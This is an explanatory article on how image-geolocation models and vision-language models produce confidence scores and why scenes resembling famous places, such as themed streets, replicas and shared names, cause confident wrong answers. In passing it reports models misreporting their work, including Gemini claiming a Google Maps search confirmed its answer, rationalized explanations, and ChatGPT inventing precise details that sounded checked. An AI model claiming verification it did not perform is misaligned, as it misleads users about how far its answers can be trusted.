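# Overconfident errors in image geolocation when a scene resembles a better-known place

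## How does a model locate a photograph, and what does its score mean?

Image geolocation means estimating where a photograph was taken from what it shows, without using the location data that a camera may store in the file. Journalists use it to check pictures, intelligence analysts use it to find people, and players of the online game GeoGuessr do it for fun. Researchers have built programs for the task since at least 2008. These programs rely on clues, which are visible features that bear on location, such as signs, roofs, plants or number plates. Many programs attach a score to the place they name. When a program is given a look-alike scene, meaning a real scene that closely resembles another, better-known place (the original), it may name the wrong country and still report a high score.

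Foshan, a city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, has a street of this kind. He Huifeng's *Chinese, unable to travel abroad, are flocking to a mock Japanese street* described a 100-metre road called Ichiban Street that drew young people who could not travel abroad because of the pandemic. It has neon signs in Japanese, Japanese road signs, a Japanese bus stop and a Japanese taxi, according to SoraNews24's *Japanese “Ichiban Street” recreated at new shopping mall in China* (2020). Some local clues remain, such as a Chinese milk tea chain where customers queue to order from a menu in simplified Chinese characters, as reported in Apple Daily's *Tokyo’s Ichiban shopping street is China’s latest copycat attraction* (2020).

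Suppose a model receives a photograph of the street and answers "Tokyo, Japan" with a score of 0.87. The street is real, but the answer is made up as an example, because nobody appears to have published a test of a geolocation model on pictures of that street. The nearest documented cases involve copies of the Eiffel Tower, including one in Las Vegas that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *HoloGeo* to show how a landmark can mislead a model. The meaning of the 0.87 would depend on the model's design, and there are three main designs.

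### Classification over map cells

*PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) treats geolocation as a choice among map cells. The researchers started with six large squares covering the globe and kept splitting cells into four until none held more than 10,000 of their photographs. They then dropped every cell with fewer than 50, which left 26,263. The cells were smaller where people had taken more photographs, such as in popular cities.

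Next they trained a neural network on 91 million photographs with known coordinates. For each photograph the target was 1 for the cell where the photographer had stood and 0 for every other cell. When a new photograph comes in, the network produces one number per cell, which engineers call a logit. A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the system returns the centre of the cell with the highest one. If z₁ to zₙ are the logits for n places, the probability of place i is:

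pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

A toy model that can choose only Tokyo, Osaka or Seoul might produce logits of 5, 3 and 1 for the Foshan photograph. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.867 for Tokyo, 0.117 for Osaka and 0.016 for Seoul. Because the formula divides every term by the total, the probabilities sum to one even though the correct answer, Foshan, is not an option.

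Lowering all three logits by the same amount does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 1, −1 and −3 again give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. So a picture that fits every listed place poorly can get the same top score as one that fits Tokyo very well. The score also depends on which places are listed. With the original logits, if the designers add Foshan as a fourth place and the same photograph gives it a logit of 4, Tokyo falls to 0.657 and Foshan receives 0.242.

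A model therefore can't answer "none of these" unless someone builds that option in, for instance as an extra output with its own training pictures or as a rule that rejects weak answers. PlaNet's final layer had one output per cell and no others, so for a photograph from a dropped cell, all the probability went to cells elsewhere. Weyand and colleagues mention oceans and the poles as places their map leaves out. Foshan is a large city and would very probably have had its own cell, so a low logit for the right cell is a more likely fault in that case than a missing cell.

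This design can represent uncertainty among the places it offers. In examples from Weyand and colleagues, PlaNet confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris but divided its probability for a fjord photograph between Norway and New Zealand. As a general example of ambiguity, they also note that a photograph of the Rialto Bridge could come from Venice or from Las Vegas, which has a replica. They do not report how PlaNet handled the replica.

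The model also assigns each probability to a cell rather than a country. It might give no Tokyo cell more than 0.3 even though its probabilities for all the cells in Japan add up to 0.9. Readers need to know whether a score is for one cell or a whole country.

### Comparison with a store of images or coordinates

IM2GPS, an older method built by James Hays and Alexei Efros in 2008, does not use cells. It searches a collection of more than six million Flickr photographs with known coordinates. The program reduced each stored photograph, and the new one, to lists of numbers describing features such as colours, textures and overall layout. It then found the stored photograph whose numbers were closest to the new one's and returned its location. The score is the distance between the two sets of numbers. A small distance means that the photographs have similar features by these measures, but they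 may still come from different places.

PlaNet was more accurate than this approach. It placed 53.6% of the 237 photographs in the IM2GPS test set within 750 km of their true location, against 35.4% for an improved version of IM2GPS. Weyand and colleagues note that PlaNet had learned from 14 times as much data.

*GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) compares a photograph with stored coordinates rather than stored photographs, because a collection of photographs covering the whole world is not feasible. The system has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector, a long list of numbers. One encodes images and builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. The other encodes a latitude and longitude. Training pulls a photograph's vector towards the vector of the place where it was taken and pushes it away from those of other points, including coordinates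 added purely as wrong answers. To locate a new photograph, the system compares its vector with a gallery of coordinate vectors and returns the coordinates whose vector is most similar.

The usual measure for such comparisons is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors in the same direction. It is informative only when compared with the similarities of other gallery entries, so a similarity of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of being right. The similarities also need not add up to a fixed total. In principle that is an advantage, because a low similarity for the best match can indicate that nothing in the gallery resembles the picture. However, a look-alike scene would tend not to produce such a low score,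 because it does resemble something in the gallery.

### Combined designs

Later systems combine the two methods. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2024) draws its cells along administrative borders, where road markings and signs often change. During training, it also gives nearby cells partial credit that shrinks with distance, whereas PlaNet treated a guess in the neighbouring cell as just as wrong as a guess on another continent. In PIGEON, a cell whose centre is 75 km further from the photograph than the correct cell's centre has a target of exp(−1), or about 0.37.

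To locate a photograph, PIGEON computes cell probabilities and keeps the five most probable cells. Within each cell, it compares the photograph with clusters of training images and picks the location of the closest match. It converts the five match distances into probabilities with another softmax and multiplies these by the cell probabilities. If cell A has a probability of 0.5 from the classifier and 0.2 from the distances, while cell B has 0.3 and 0.6, the products are 0.10 and 0.18. PIGEON then chooses B, although the classifier ranked A higher. A close match to stored images can therefore correct the classifier's first choice or replace a correct choice with a wrong one.

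In *OpenStreetView-5M*, Astruc, Dufour and colleagues compared the designs on one collection of street-level photographs, with 4.9 million for training and 210,122 for testing. No training image lay within 1 km of a test image, so no method could succeed by finding the same spot. With the same small image encoder, classification over 11,000 cells named the right country for 54.8% of the test photographs, a hybrid that also estimated the position inside the cell reached 60.8%, and retrieval of the nearest training image reached 49.3%. At city level, retrieval was more accurate than the hybrid, at 13.1% against 5.7%. Larger encoders raised retrieval's country accuracy to as much as 73.4%. Errors were larger in regions with few training images, such as South America, but the correlation between image density and error was only −0.25.

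These systems are now mostly of historical interest as tools, but their scores are easier to interpret than those of their successors because each comes from an explicit calculation.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM), such as Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, takes images and text and answers in text. Given a photograph and an instruction, the model writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the photograph and the text so far. It can answer with any place it can name, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it can also reply "somewhere in East Asia" or "I cannot tell". Researchers call both kinds of reply abstention, whether the model gives only a coarser location or declines to answer.

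The slides for Hays's lecture *Geolocation* include a typical instruction for the model to act as a professional GeoGuessr player, name a country and city, and list its evidence, such as lane markings, vegetation, soil, bollards and language. For one rural road, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a white-painted house, Soviet-type concrete utility poles, a bus stop and faint Cyrillic lettering, then named a village near Zolotonosha in Ukraine. Its answer also included a claim that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location.

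The model's list of clues is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. Hays calls such explanations rationalizations. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared VLM explanations with those of expert players and found that experts narrow down the possibilities clue by clue, while VLMs tend to justify a place. It also found that most of the features VLMs cite take up many pixels, whereas experts often rely on small ones. On the Foshan street, the tea menu is small compared with the gate.

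A VLM gives no score unless someone asks for one. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted an answer from OpenAI's o3 that named the Eiffel Tower replica near Hangzhou and gave its latitude and longitude to four decimals, with no indication of confidence. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) asks models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) asks for a percentage on questions that include where photographs of Japan were taken. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The number may reflect the strength of the evidence, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does.

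VLMs also compute probabilities for the words they might write, and researchers with suitable access can read these. Zhou and colleagues use an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to read the probability it assigns to a given location label. An ordinary user sees only the model's stated confidence, which can differ from this probability.

### Why the scores do not compare

The 0.87 for the Foshan photograph could mean one of three things, depending on the system. A classifier's score of 0.87 means it assigned Tokyo 87% of the probability across its candidate places. In a comparison system, 0.87 is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is about 30 degrees. A VLM generates "87%" as text, and that figure may not match how often the model is right.

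Each score also depends on choices unrelated to the photograph. Splitting the Tokyo cell into four will probably lower the classifier's top probability, retraining the encoders can shift every cosine similarity, and rewording the question can change a VLM's stated confidence. A classifier's 0.87 therefore can't be compared directly with a VLM's 80%. Comparing the two systems requires collecting many answers from each and counting how many are correct at each score level.

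### Distance error, accuracy and calibration

Distance error is the distance over the earth's surface between the predicted point and the true one. For points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, on a sphere of radius r, researchers use the haversine formula:

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

If a model answers Tokyo for a photograph taken in Foshan, its error is about 2,900 km. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reports a much larger error, in which o3 placed a photograph from central Illinois on the Japanese island of Honshu, 10,500 km away. The comment does not describe the scene, so it gives no evidence about errors caused by resemblance between places.

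Researchers report either the mean or the median error over a set of photographs. The best combined model of Astruc and colleagues had a mean error of 1,814 km, although more than half of its answers fell within 250 km. A few answers on the wrong continent can raise the mean while barely changing the median. Mistakes about look-alike scenes are likely to be rare and very large, so a low median can hide them.

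Accuracy at a threshold is the share of answers that fall within a given distance of the true location. Researchers use five distances, each with a conventional name. The table applies them to the Foshan photograph. It also includes the results that Haas and colleagues list for PlaNet and for PIGEOTTO, their model for general photographs, on a standard set of about 3,000 Flickr pictures.

| Threshold | Conventional level | An answer for Foshan that would count as correct | PlaNet | PIGEOTTO |
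|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Street | A point 600 m down the road | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| 25 km | City | Central Guangzhou, about 20 km away | 24.8% | 36.7% |
| 200 km | Region | Hong Kong, about 130 km away | 34.3% | 53.8% |
| 750 km | Country | Haiphong, Vietnam, about 700 km away | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| 2,500 km | Continent | Fukuoka, Japan, about 2,050 km away | 64.6% | 85.3% |

The five tests measure distance, so their names are only approximate. An answer in Vietnam passes the "country" test for a Chinese street, and a Japanese city can pass the "continent" test for the same street, though Tokyo fails all five. When studying errors about look-alike scenes, checking the country itself as well as the distance is safer. The percentages also need careful reading, because Astruc and colleagues judged by eye that 35% of the pictures in this set contain too little information to locate.

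A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, and overconfident when its confidence is higher than that share. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are. Both terms depend on what counts as "right", since a model can be well calibrated about countries and badly overconfident about streets.

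Both terms also describe groups of answers. One wrong answer at 90% confidence does not make a model overconfident, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong. A model can also be well calibrated on a whole set of photographs but overconfident on part of it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right, so its calibration over the whole set is perfect. If 20 of the photographs show look-alike scenes and the model places only two of them correctly, it is right 10% of the time on those 20, still at 90% confidence. The overall accuracy does not reveal this because the results on the other 980 photographs offset the errors.

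A high score does not guarantee that a given answer is correct, even for ordinary scenes. *GeoSEAN* (2026) describes a classifier for countries in Southeast Asia, many of which share similar vegetation, vehicles and shopfronts. Scores for its correct answers cluster above 0.9, but some wrong answers also score near or above that level. These results come from countries that look similar, not from tests on replicas or themed streets.

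### How good are current models?

The strongest figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). Its researchers used 6,000 Flickr photographs, balanced across continents, after removing pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no access to search, metadata or other tools. Anthropic compared them with humans using results from GeoGuessr matches that Haas and colleagues had collected.

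| Model or group of players | Images | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Flickr | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | Flickr | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | Flickr | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | Flickr | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Flickr | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | Street View | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | Street View | 174 km | not given |
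| GeoGuessr Gold Division | Street View | 1,714 km | not given |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photographs. The players, however, saw Google Street View scenes in which they could turn and move, while the models received single still images from a much more varied set. The figures are therefore better evidence that the best models now perform in the range of expert players than they are for any exact ranking. Old Flickr pictures may also have been in the training data, but Anthropic repeated the test with images from after the models' knowledge cutoff and reports a similar distribution of results, which makes simple memorisation less likely.

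A median error of 37 km means that half of the answers were off by more than that. The post includes a Cape Town pub that two of the models confused with a more famous namesake. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed far more photographs within 1 km of their true locations.

In October, Postma and Ramalho tested Anthropic's claim for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026). They used 52 photographs that had never been online, which makes this a cleaner test of inference than most. They chose some for their difficulty and asked each system for a single pair of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km, and the leading ones placed more than half within 25 km. None came close to finding the exact spot every time. Each photograph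 is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Both tests graded the models on distance, which is not enough to determine whether a model's confidence was justified. The models rarely abstained in Bellingcat's test. The fast version of GeoSeer, a commercial service, declined four of the 52 photographs as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral's model declined one for lack of information.

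## What do these errors look like, and how often do they occur?

Most published tests of geolocation models report how far each answer was from the true location but do not sort the errors by cause. The evidence about look-alike scenes is therefore mainly single photographs that researchers or journalists chose to describe, plus one small experiment on Chinatowns. A wrong answer is evidence only if there is some reason to think that a resemblance to another place caused it, and there is no such reason for several of the reported errors.

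It helps to group the examples by what the scene shares with the better-known place: a monument, the design of a whole street, the culture of a community, a name or just a general style. The kind of resemblance affects which clues remain to reveal the true location.

### Copied monuments

A replica of a famous monument usually reproduces little of the original's surroundings. The Eiffel Tower has copies in Las Vegas and in Tianducheng, a housing development near Hangzhou in eastern China, among other places. Most of the clues that distinguish these copies from the original are in the surroundings. The Las Vegas tower rises out of a casino building, and the Tianducheng tower stands among Chinese apartment blocks and shop signs. A photograph cropped tightly to the ironwork leaves out these clues.

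Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested their system, *G3*, on pictures of the Eiffel Tower and of copies in the United States and China. G3 holds vectors for about 4.12 million Flickr photographs with known coordinates. It finds the photographs most similar to a new picture and passes their coordinates to GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, which proposes locations. G3 uses four versions of the prompt, each with a different number of reference coordinates, including one with none. A pair of encoders then compares the picture with every proposed location, and the system returns the best match.

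G3 located the original and the American copy but mislocated the Chinese copy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the American tower has more objects around it that help to place it, and that the lack of such objects around the Chinese tower led to the error. They did not test this, for example by masking the surroundings of the American copy. The photograph collection may also contain more pictures of the American copy, or GPT-4V may be better at recognizing it. It is also unclear which stage failed. GPT-4V may never have proposed the Chinese location, or it may have proposed it and the encoders ranked another candidate higher.

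Relying on landmarks works well for most photographs. Jia and colleagues compared pictures that G3 located well with those it located badly, and found that the well-located ones often showed prominent landmarks or regional features such as buildings, decorations and symbols. Large errors were more common for oceans and snow scenes, which contain few clues to their location. Errors about copied monuments are hard to anticipate because pictures of them resemble the ones that are easy to locate.

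There is also evidence that models can avoid mistaking a scene for the famous place it resembles. G3 placed one of the two copies correctly, and the o3 answer posted on Astral Codex Ten named the copy near Hangzhou, so at least one later model can suggest that location. In another example from Jia and colleagues, G3 placed a photograph in Paris that shows a man in France holding an American flag beside the words "United States of America" in French.

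### Themed streets and towns

A themed street copies much more of the scene. Ichiban Street in Foshan is one example, and China also has larger developments of this kind. Thames Town, on the outskirts of Shanghai, imitates an English town, and a development in Huizhou, Guangdong, copies the Austrian lakeside village of Hallstatt.

Some clues are hard for a developer to change. Traffic keeps right in China and left in England and Japan, so a moving car could distinguish Thames Town from England or the Foshan street from Tokyo. Subtropical plants would be more useful for the Hallstatt copy, because Austria also drives on the right. Legible number plates help in all of these places, and plates from Guangdong begin with the character 粤. Menus, payment codes and the high-rise buildings behind a themed street can also reveal the location.

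Visitors may leave many of these clues out of their photographs without meaning to deceive anyone. People go to a mock Japanese street because it looks Japanese, and they are likely to frame their photographs to show that. A close shot of a lantern-lit alley could therefore be much harder to locate than a wide shot of the same street from its entrance.

If Jia and colleagues are right in G3 that surrounding objects helped with the American tower, a themed street should be harder to locate than an isolated monument, because designers fill the street with objects that point to the wrong country. There are no direct tests of this, and the prediction depends on an untested explanation of one error.

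### Diaspora districts

A Chinatown resembles streets in China because people with family ties to China have lived and traded there. Its builders usually did not intend it to be mistaken for a street in China, and it still has local road signs, vehicles and buildings.

Chinatowns are the one type of look-alike scene for which there are figures. In *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten images from an established Chinatown in each of six cities on different continents. They collected three answers per image. Each percentage in the table is the share of 30 answers that named the right city.

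| Chinatown | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Johannesburg | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Lima | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| London | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| New York | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sydney | 100.0% | 76.7% |

Overall, GPT-4o was right in 159 of 180 answers (88%) and Gemini in 151 (84%). If the models had answered "China" because of the Chinese characters and red lanterns, both totals would have been close to zero. The figures support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not rely exclusively on such obvious cues.

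The models may have scored low on Johannesburg's Chinatown mostly because they are weaker on African cities in general. In the paper's main test, on street views of 60 large cities, GPT-4o named the right city in 55.8% of its answers for African cities and Gemini in 62.2%, close to their results for the Johannesburg Chinatown. The published results also give only the share of correct answers, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's 13 wrong answers for Johannesburg were Chinese cities, other South African cities or something else.

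Huang and colleagues also tested ordinary street views from Bangkok and Sydney, which allows a closer comparison with the Chinatowns there. GPT-4o was right more often in the Chinatowns than on ordinary streets (90.0% against 63.3% in Bangkok, and 100% against 90.0% in Sydney). Gemini was right less often in Bangkok's Chinatown (73.3% against 83.3%) and slightly more often in Sydney's (76.7% against 73.3%). Each group contains only ten images, and a model's three answers about the same image are likely to agree, so none of these differences is firm. But they give no sign that Chinese decoration consistently lowers accuracy.

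An obscure themed street is probably harder to locate than a famous one. Tourists have photographed the Chinatowns of London and New York for decades, and much has been written about them, so a model may recognise the actual street. The Foshan street dates only from 2020 and probably appears in far fewer labelled pictures.

In a Chinatown, Chinese shop signs next to English street signs also suggest a short list of well-known districts, and a guess from that list will often be right. This may have inflated the New York result in particular, since a model that answered "New York" for every English-speaking Chinatown would get all the New York images right without being able to tell the districts apart. Huang and colleagues found that VLMs over-predict large, famous cities. Testing Chinatowns in smaller cities would show how much of the models' success depends on the city being famous.

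### Shared names

Two places can also share a name without looking much alike. This is a borderline case of a look-alike scene, but a model can still choose the better-known place over the correct one.

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 test, in which one photograph showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 placed the pub correctly by combining clues in the picture with its knowledge of the world. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, about 11,300 km from Cape Town. Opus 5 went back and forth in its written reasoning and chose Melbourne, which is about 10,300 km from Cape Town and has neither pub.

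The models had read the sign correctly but treated the name as if it identified only one place. Driving side and language often distinguish countries, but they would not have helped much here because South Africa, New Zealand and Australia all drive on the left and use English on signs. A telephone number, a local beer advertisement or a number plate would have been more useful. Cape Town plates, for example, begin with CA.

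Opus 5's answer shows that a famous namesake can contribute to an error even when the model doesn't choose the famous place as its answer. A count of how often models answered with the original would miss this error. Anthropic uses the pub to illustrate its view that the large improvement from Opus to the Mythos models came from better world knowledge and vision. The example fits that explanation, but it is one picture selected from a set of 6,000, and it doesn't show how many other errors involved shared names.

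### General style

Many places look alike without one being a copy of the other. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o placed urban scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice. LLaMA-3.2-11B, a much smaller model from Meta, mistook a clean, orderly street in Brasília for Sydney, and high-rise buildings in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk for New York.

Huang and colleagues see a pattern in which models associate modern city scenes with rich countries and rural or less developed scenes with poorer ones. As examples of the second tendency, they cite Gemini placing a Moscow image in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and a Madrid image in Seville. The Madrid example is weak support because both cities are in Spain.

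Cape Town and the other two cities all have dry summers, a coastline and hills or mountains close to the sea, so their streets may share plants, light and building styles. A model could confuse them for that reason alone, which is a simpler explanation than one based on wealth. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing modern streets from rich and poor countries with similar climates. Huang and colleagues present these errors as examples without counting them.

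The side of the road that cars drive on would again have helped. South Africa drives on the left, while the United States and France drive on the right, so one moving car could rule out both of GPT-4o's answers. The same clue distinguishes Brasília from Sydney. Cars drive on the right in both Krasnoyarsk and New York, but Cyrillic lettering would distinguish them.

Similar confusions occur between natural landscapes, over shorter distances. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos* quotes a reporter who gave PIGEON five unpublished photographs from a trip across America. The system placed a photo taken along the front range of the mountains in Wyoming more than a hundred miles away, along the front range in Colorado. This error is easy to understand, and the guess was still in the right country. PIGEON did well on other photos, locating a San Francisco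 street to within a few blocks and a Yellowstone campsite to within about 35 miles.

Skilled human players handle this kind of resemblance by looking for features that change at a border. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* gives an example in which a player named Casapu sees what looks like a eucalyptus forest, which could be in northern Portugal or the neighbouring Spanish region of Galicia. He chooses Galicia because the signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. Casapu says he starts with infrastructure, such as roads and electricity poles, because it is often consistent throughout a country, and looks at vegetation later.

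That method works well when two places look alike by chance. It is less reliable on a themed street, where the designers may have copied the infrastructure too. A player who trusted the road signs on Ichiban Street would guess Japan.

### Photographs with an uncertain cause

Journalists have tested chatbots on their own photographs and published some striking mistakes. These tests are valuable because the journalists know the correct locations and the pictures have often not been posted online before, but the journalists do not always establish why an answer was wrong.

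One of Bellingcat's test photographs shows a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a repost of Bellingcat's article on its August 2025 trial, most older models placed the photograph in the Netherlands but failed to name the town. Many named Scheveningen, a seaside town that also has a Ferris wheel. dcod.ch's *Les LLMs surpassent-ils Google Lens en géolocalisation visuelle ?* (2025), a summary of Bellingcat's first trial that June, adds that the wheel in the photograph was temporary and that the site the models named was more popular.

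The Scheveningen answers are a reasonable example of a look-alike error. Both places have a prominent wheel, Scheveningen is better known, and several models chose it. The photograph also contained a clue that separates the two, because it showed the wheel among dunes, while the one at Scheveningen stands on a pier. The towns are less than 20 km apart, so these wrong answers would count as correct under the 25 km "city" test.

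GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the same photograph on a beach in France, which is a wrong-country error, but there isn't enough information to call it a look-alike case. The article does not name the beach or describe any feature that it shares with Noordwijk. The models may have chosen France because the scene resembled a particular resort, because it looked generally like a North Sea or Channel coast, or for some other reason. Google's AI Mode was the first tool in Bellingcat's trials to name Noordwijk, so the picture did contain enough evidence for a correct answer or at least a good guess.

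*AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), describes a test of six models and tools on ten photographs from ten countries. Before the test, the outlet's fact-checkers rated each photo by how much useful information it contained. They judged a photo of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, because it showed a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building. The photo ranked only seventh in the combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan.

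Gemini may have been misled by the tall downtown buildings, which could resemble those in a Japanese city, or by Little Tokyo, which is only a few blocks from the Hall of Justice, but both explanations are guesses. The outlet ran the test once, on ten pictures, and warns that the results may be partly random, so Gemini might name the correct city if the test were repeated.

In the same test, the picture with the best combined score was one from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated as moderately difficult, at 5 on a scale of 10. All six tools placed it within 1 km. How hard a scene looks to a person is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a model will place it correctly.

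Some wrong answers have causes outside the scene. In Bellingcat's June 2025 trial, dcod.ch reports, the user's name influenced Grok to place a Swiss field in the Netherlands. Gemini placed an alley in Singapore in Thailand because it confused the writing systems on display, an error that involves a resemblance between scripts rather than places. ChatGPT read the address from a letterbox label.

Chatbots also misplace news footage. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, routinely asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online. Grok identified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and it also said that a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT wrongly said that the Glasgow clip matched footage from an Israeli news outlet, and it gave an incorrect date and street name.

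Resemblance could explain these errors, since fires at night can look much the same in any city and images of attacks on Tel Aviv were prominent in the news at the time. But Full Fact's reporters were asking about existing claims, so their questions may have named the wrong location, and the chatbot may have accepted or elaborated on it. Testing for resemblance would require showing the models the same frames with a question that mentions no place. Whatever the cause, the precise details in ChatGPT's answer made it sound as if the model had checked.

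### How common are they?

None of these cases gives a general error rate. The G3 example has only two copies of a monument and one failure. The copies were not a random sample of all replicas, and even if they had been, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 1% to 99%. The Chinatown test is larger, with 60 images, but it covers only established districts, so its error rates of 12% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini can't be assumed to hold for themed streets.

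Larger tests can at least show the highest possible rate of look-alike errors in their own images. On the 60 large cities in the main test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o named the right country in 81.3% of its answers and Gemini in 84.6%, so at most about 19% and 15% of their answers named the wrong country. Look-alike errors can be only part of that, since poor pictures, missing clues and gaps in knowledge also lead to wrong countries.

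How often users meet these errors depends on what share of their photographs show look-alike scenes and how often a model gets those scenes wrong. If 1% of photographs showed look-alikes and a model failed on half of them, one photograph in 200 would produce such an error. Both input figures are hypothetical, because no reliable estimate of either exists. The share of look-alikes would also vary a great deal between users. A fact-checker who handles viral travel pictures probably sees more replicas than someone sorting family photographs.

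Small tests can easily contain no look-alike scenes. If these scenes made up the same invented share of 1%, a random set of 52 photographs, the number in Bellingcat's latest test, would have a 59% chance of including none. A model could do well on such a set and still fail on every replica.

The published examples are also a biased selection. Researchers and journalists tend to report surprising or amusing mistakes, and few people would write about a model that correctly identified a replica, so the errors look more common than they are. But some errors go unnoticed. If a chatbot tells someone that a photograph of a mock Japanese street was taken in Tokyo, the answer looks right, and the user has little reason to check it.

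Some of the older mistakes would probably not recur with newer models. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old, and Postma and Ramalho found that the models available in October 2026 were markedly better at geolocation than those Bellingcat had tested in 2025. But newer models are not always better. In the August 2025 trial, GPT-5 did worse overall than the older o4-mini-high, and it chose the wrong country for a city street that o4-mini-high had correctly named.

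The reports also give little information about confidence. For the Eiffel Tower copies, the Chinatowns, the Stags Head pub, Cape Town and Noordwijk, they record the models' answers or whether they were right, but no confidence scores. GIJN's repost says that even the best tools sometimes "confidently point to the wrong location", but this describes how the answers sounded to the testers. These cases are therefore evidence that models make such mistakes, but they don't show how high the models' confidence scores were.

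## Why does a familiar-looking scene get a high score?

A model's training data usually contains far more photographs of a famous place than of its copies. Because of this imbalance, the model can give a wrong answer a very high score even if it handles every clue correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. The numbers in the two examples below are invented.

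### The ratio in the training data

Suppose 1,000 training photographs share the same look, such as a narrow alley with paper lanterns and Japanese signs. Of these, 980 show the original place and 20 show a copy. A model that uses only the look cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to give the original the same probability, q, for all 1,000.

Training moves q towards 0.98. Classifiers usually learn by reducing a penalty of −ln p for each photograph, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct place. The average penalty here is:

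−0.98 ln q − 0.02 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals 0.98, the share of the photographs that show the original. In a softmax classifier, the original's logit is then higher than the copy's by ln 49, or about 3.9.

If new photographs arrive in the same ratio, the model is well calibrated overall, but it is wrong with 98% confidence about every photograph of the copy. If half of the new photographs showed the copy, the model would be right only half the time but would still give a score of 98%.

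Other clues can change the answer, but they have to overcome starting odds of 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. Written in terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

new odds of original to copy = old odds × P(clue | original) / P(clue | copy)

The two probabilities are the chances of finding the clue in a photograph of the original and in one of the copy. A clue that is equally common in both leaves the odds unchanged. A clue must be more than 49 times as common in the copy to make the copy the more probable answer. A clue that is 10 times as common in the copy only reduces the odds for the original to 4.9 to 1, a probability of 83%. Two independent clues of that strength favour the copy by 100 to 1, which raises its probability to 67%.

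A single clue would have more effect if the training set included more photographs of the copy. With 900 photographs of the original and 100 of the copy, the starting odds would be 9 to 1 in favor of the original, and one clue favoring the copy by 10 to 1 would raise the copy's probability to 53%.

The imbalance also makes the deciding clue less likely to be learned. At q = 0.98, a model that ignores the clue has an average penalty of about 0.10, so learning even a perfect clue could lower the penalty by no more than that. With 500 photographs of each place, the penalty would be 0.69, and learning a perfect clue would lower it by about seven times as much.

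Despite these errors, priors usually improve accuracy. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse task, in which a model is given the location and labels what a photograph shows. Location information raised a specialised model's accuracy on one set of species photographs from 60.2% to 73.5%, probably because many species live only in certain regions. On everyday photographs, accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 51.2%. The paper also cites earlier benchmarks in which location information increased both accuracy and geographic bias. A prior in a geolocation model could similarly reduce errors overall while increasing them in places that the training data rarely show.

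### Clues that come as a package

The calculation with two clues assumed that they were independent, meaning that in a given place, finding one does not change the chance of finding the other. This assumption can fail badly on a themed street.

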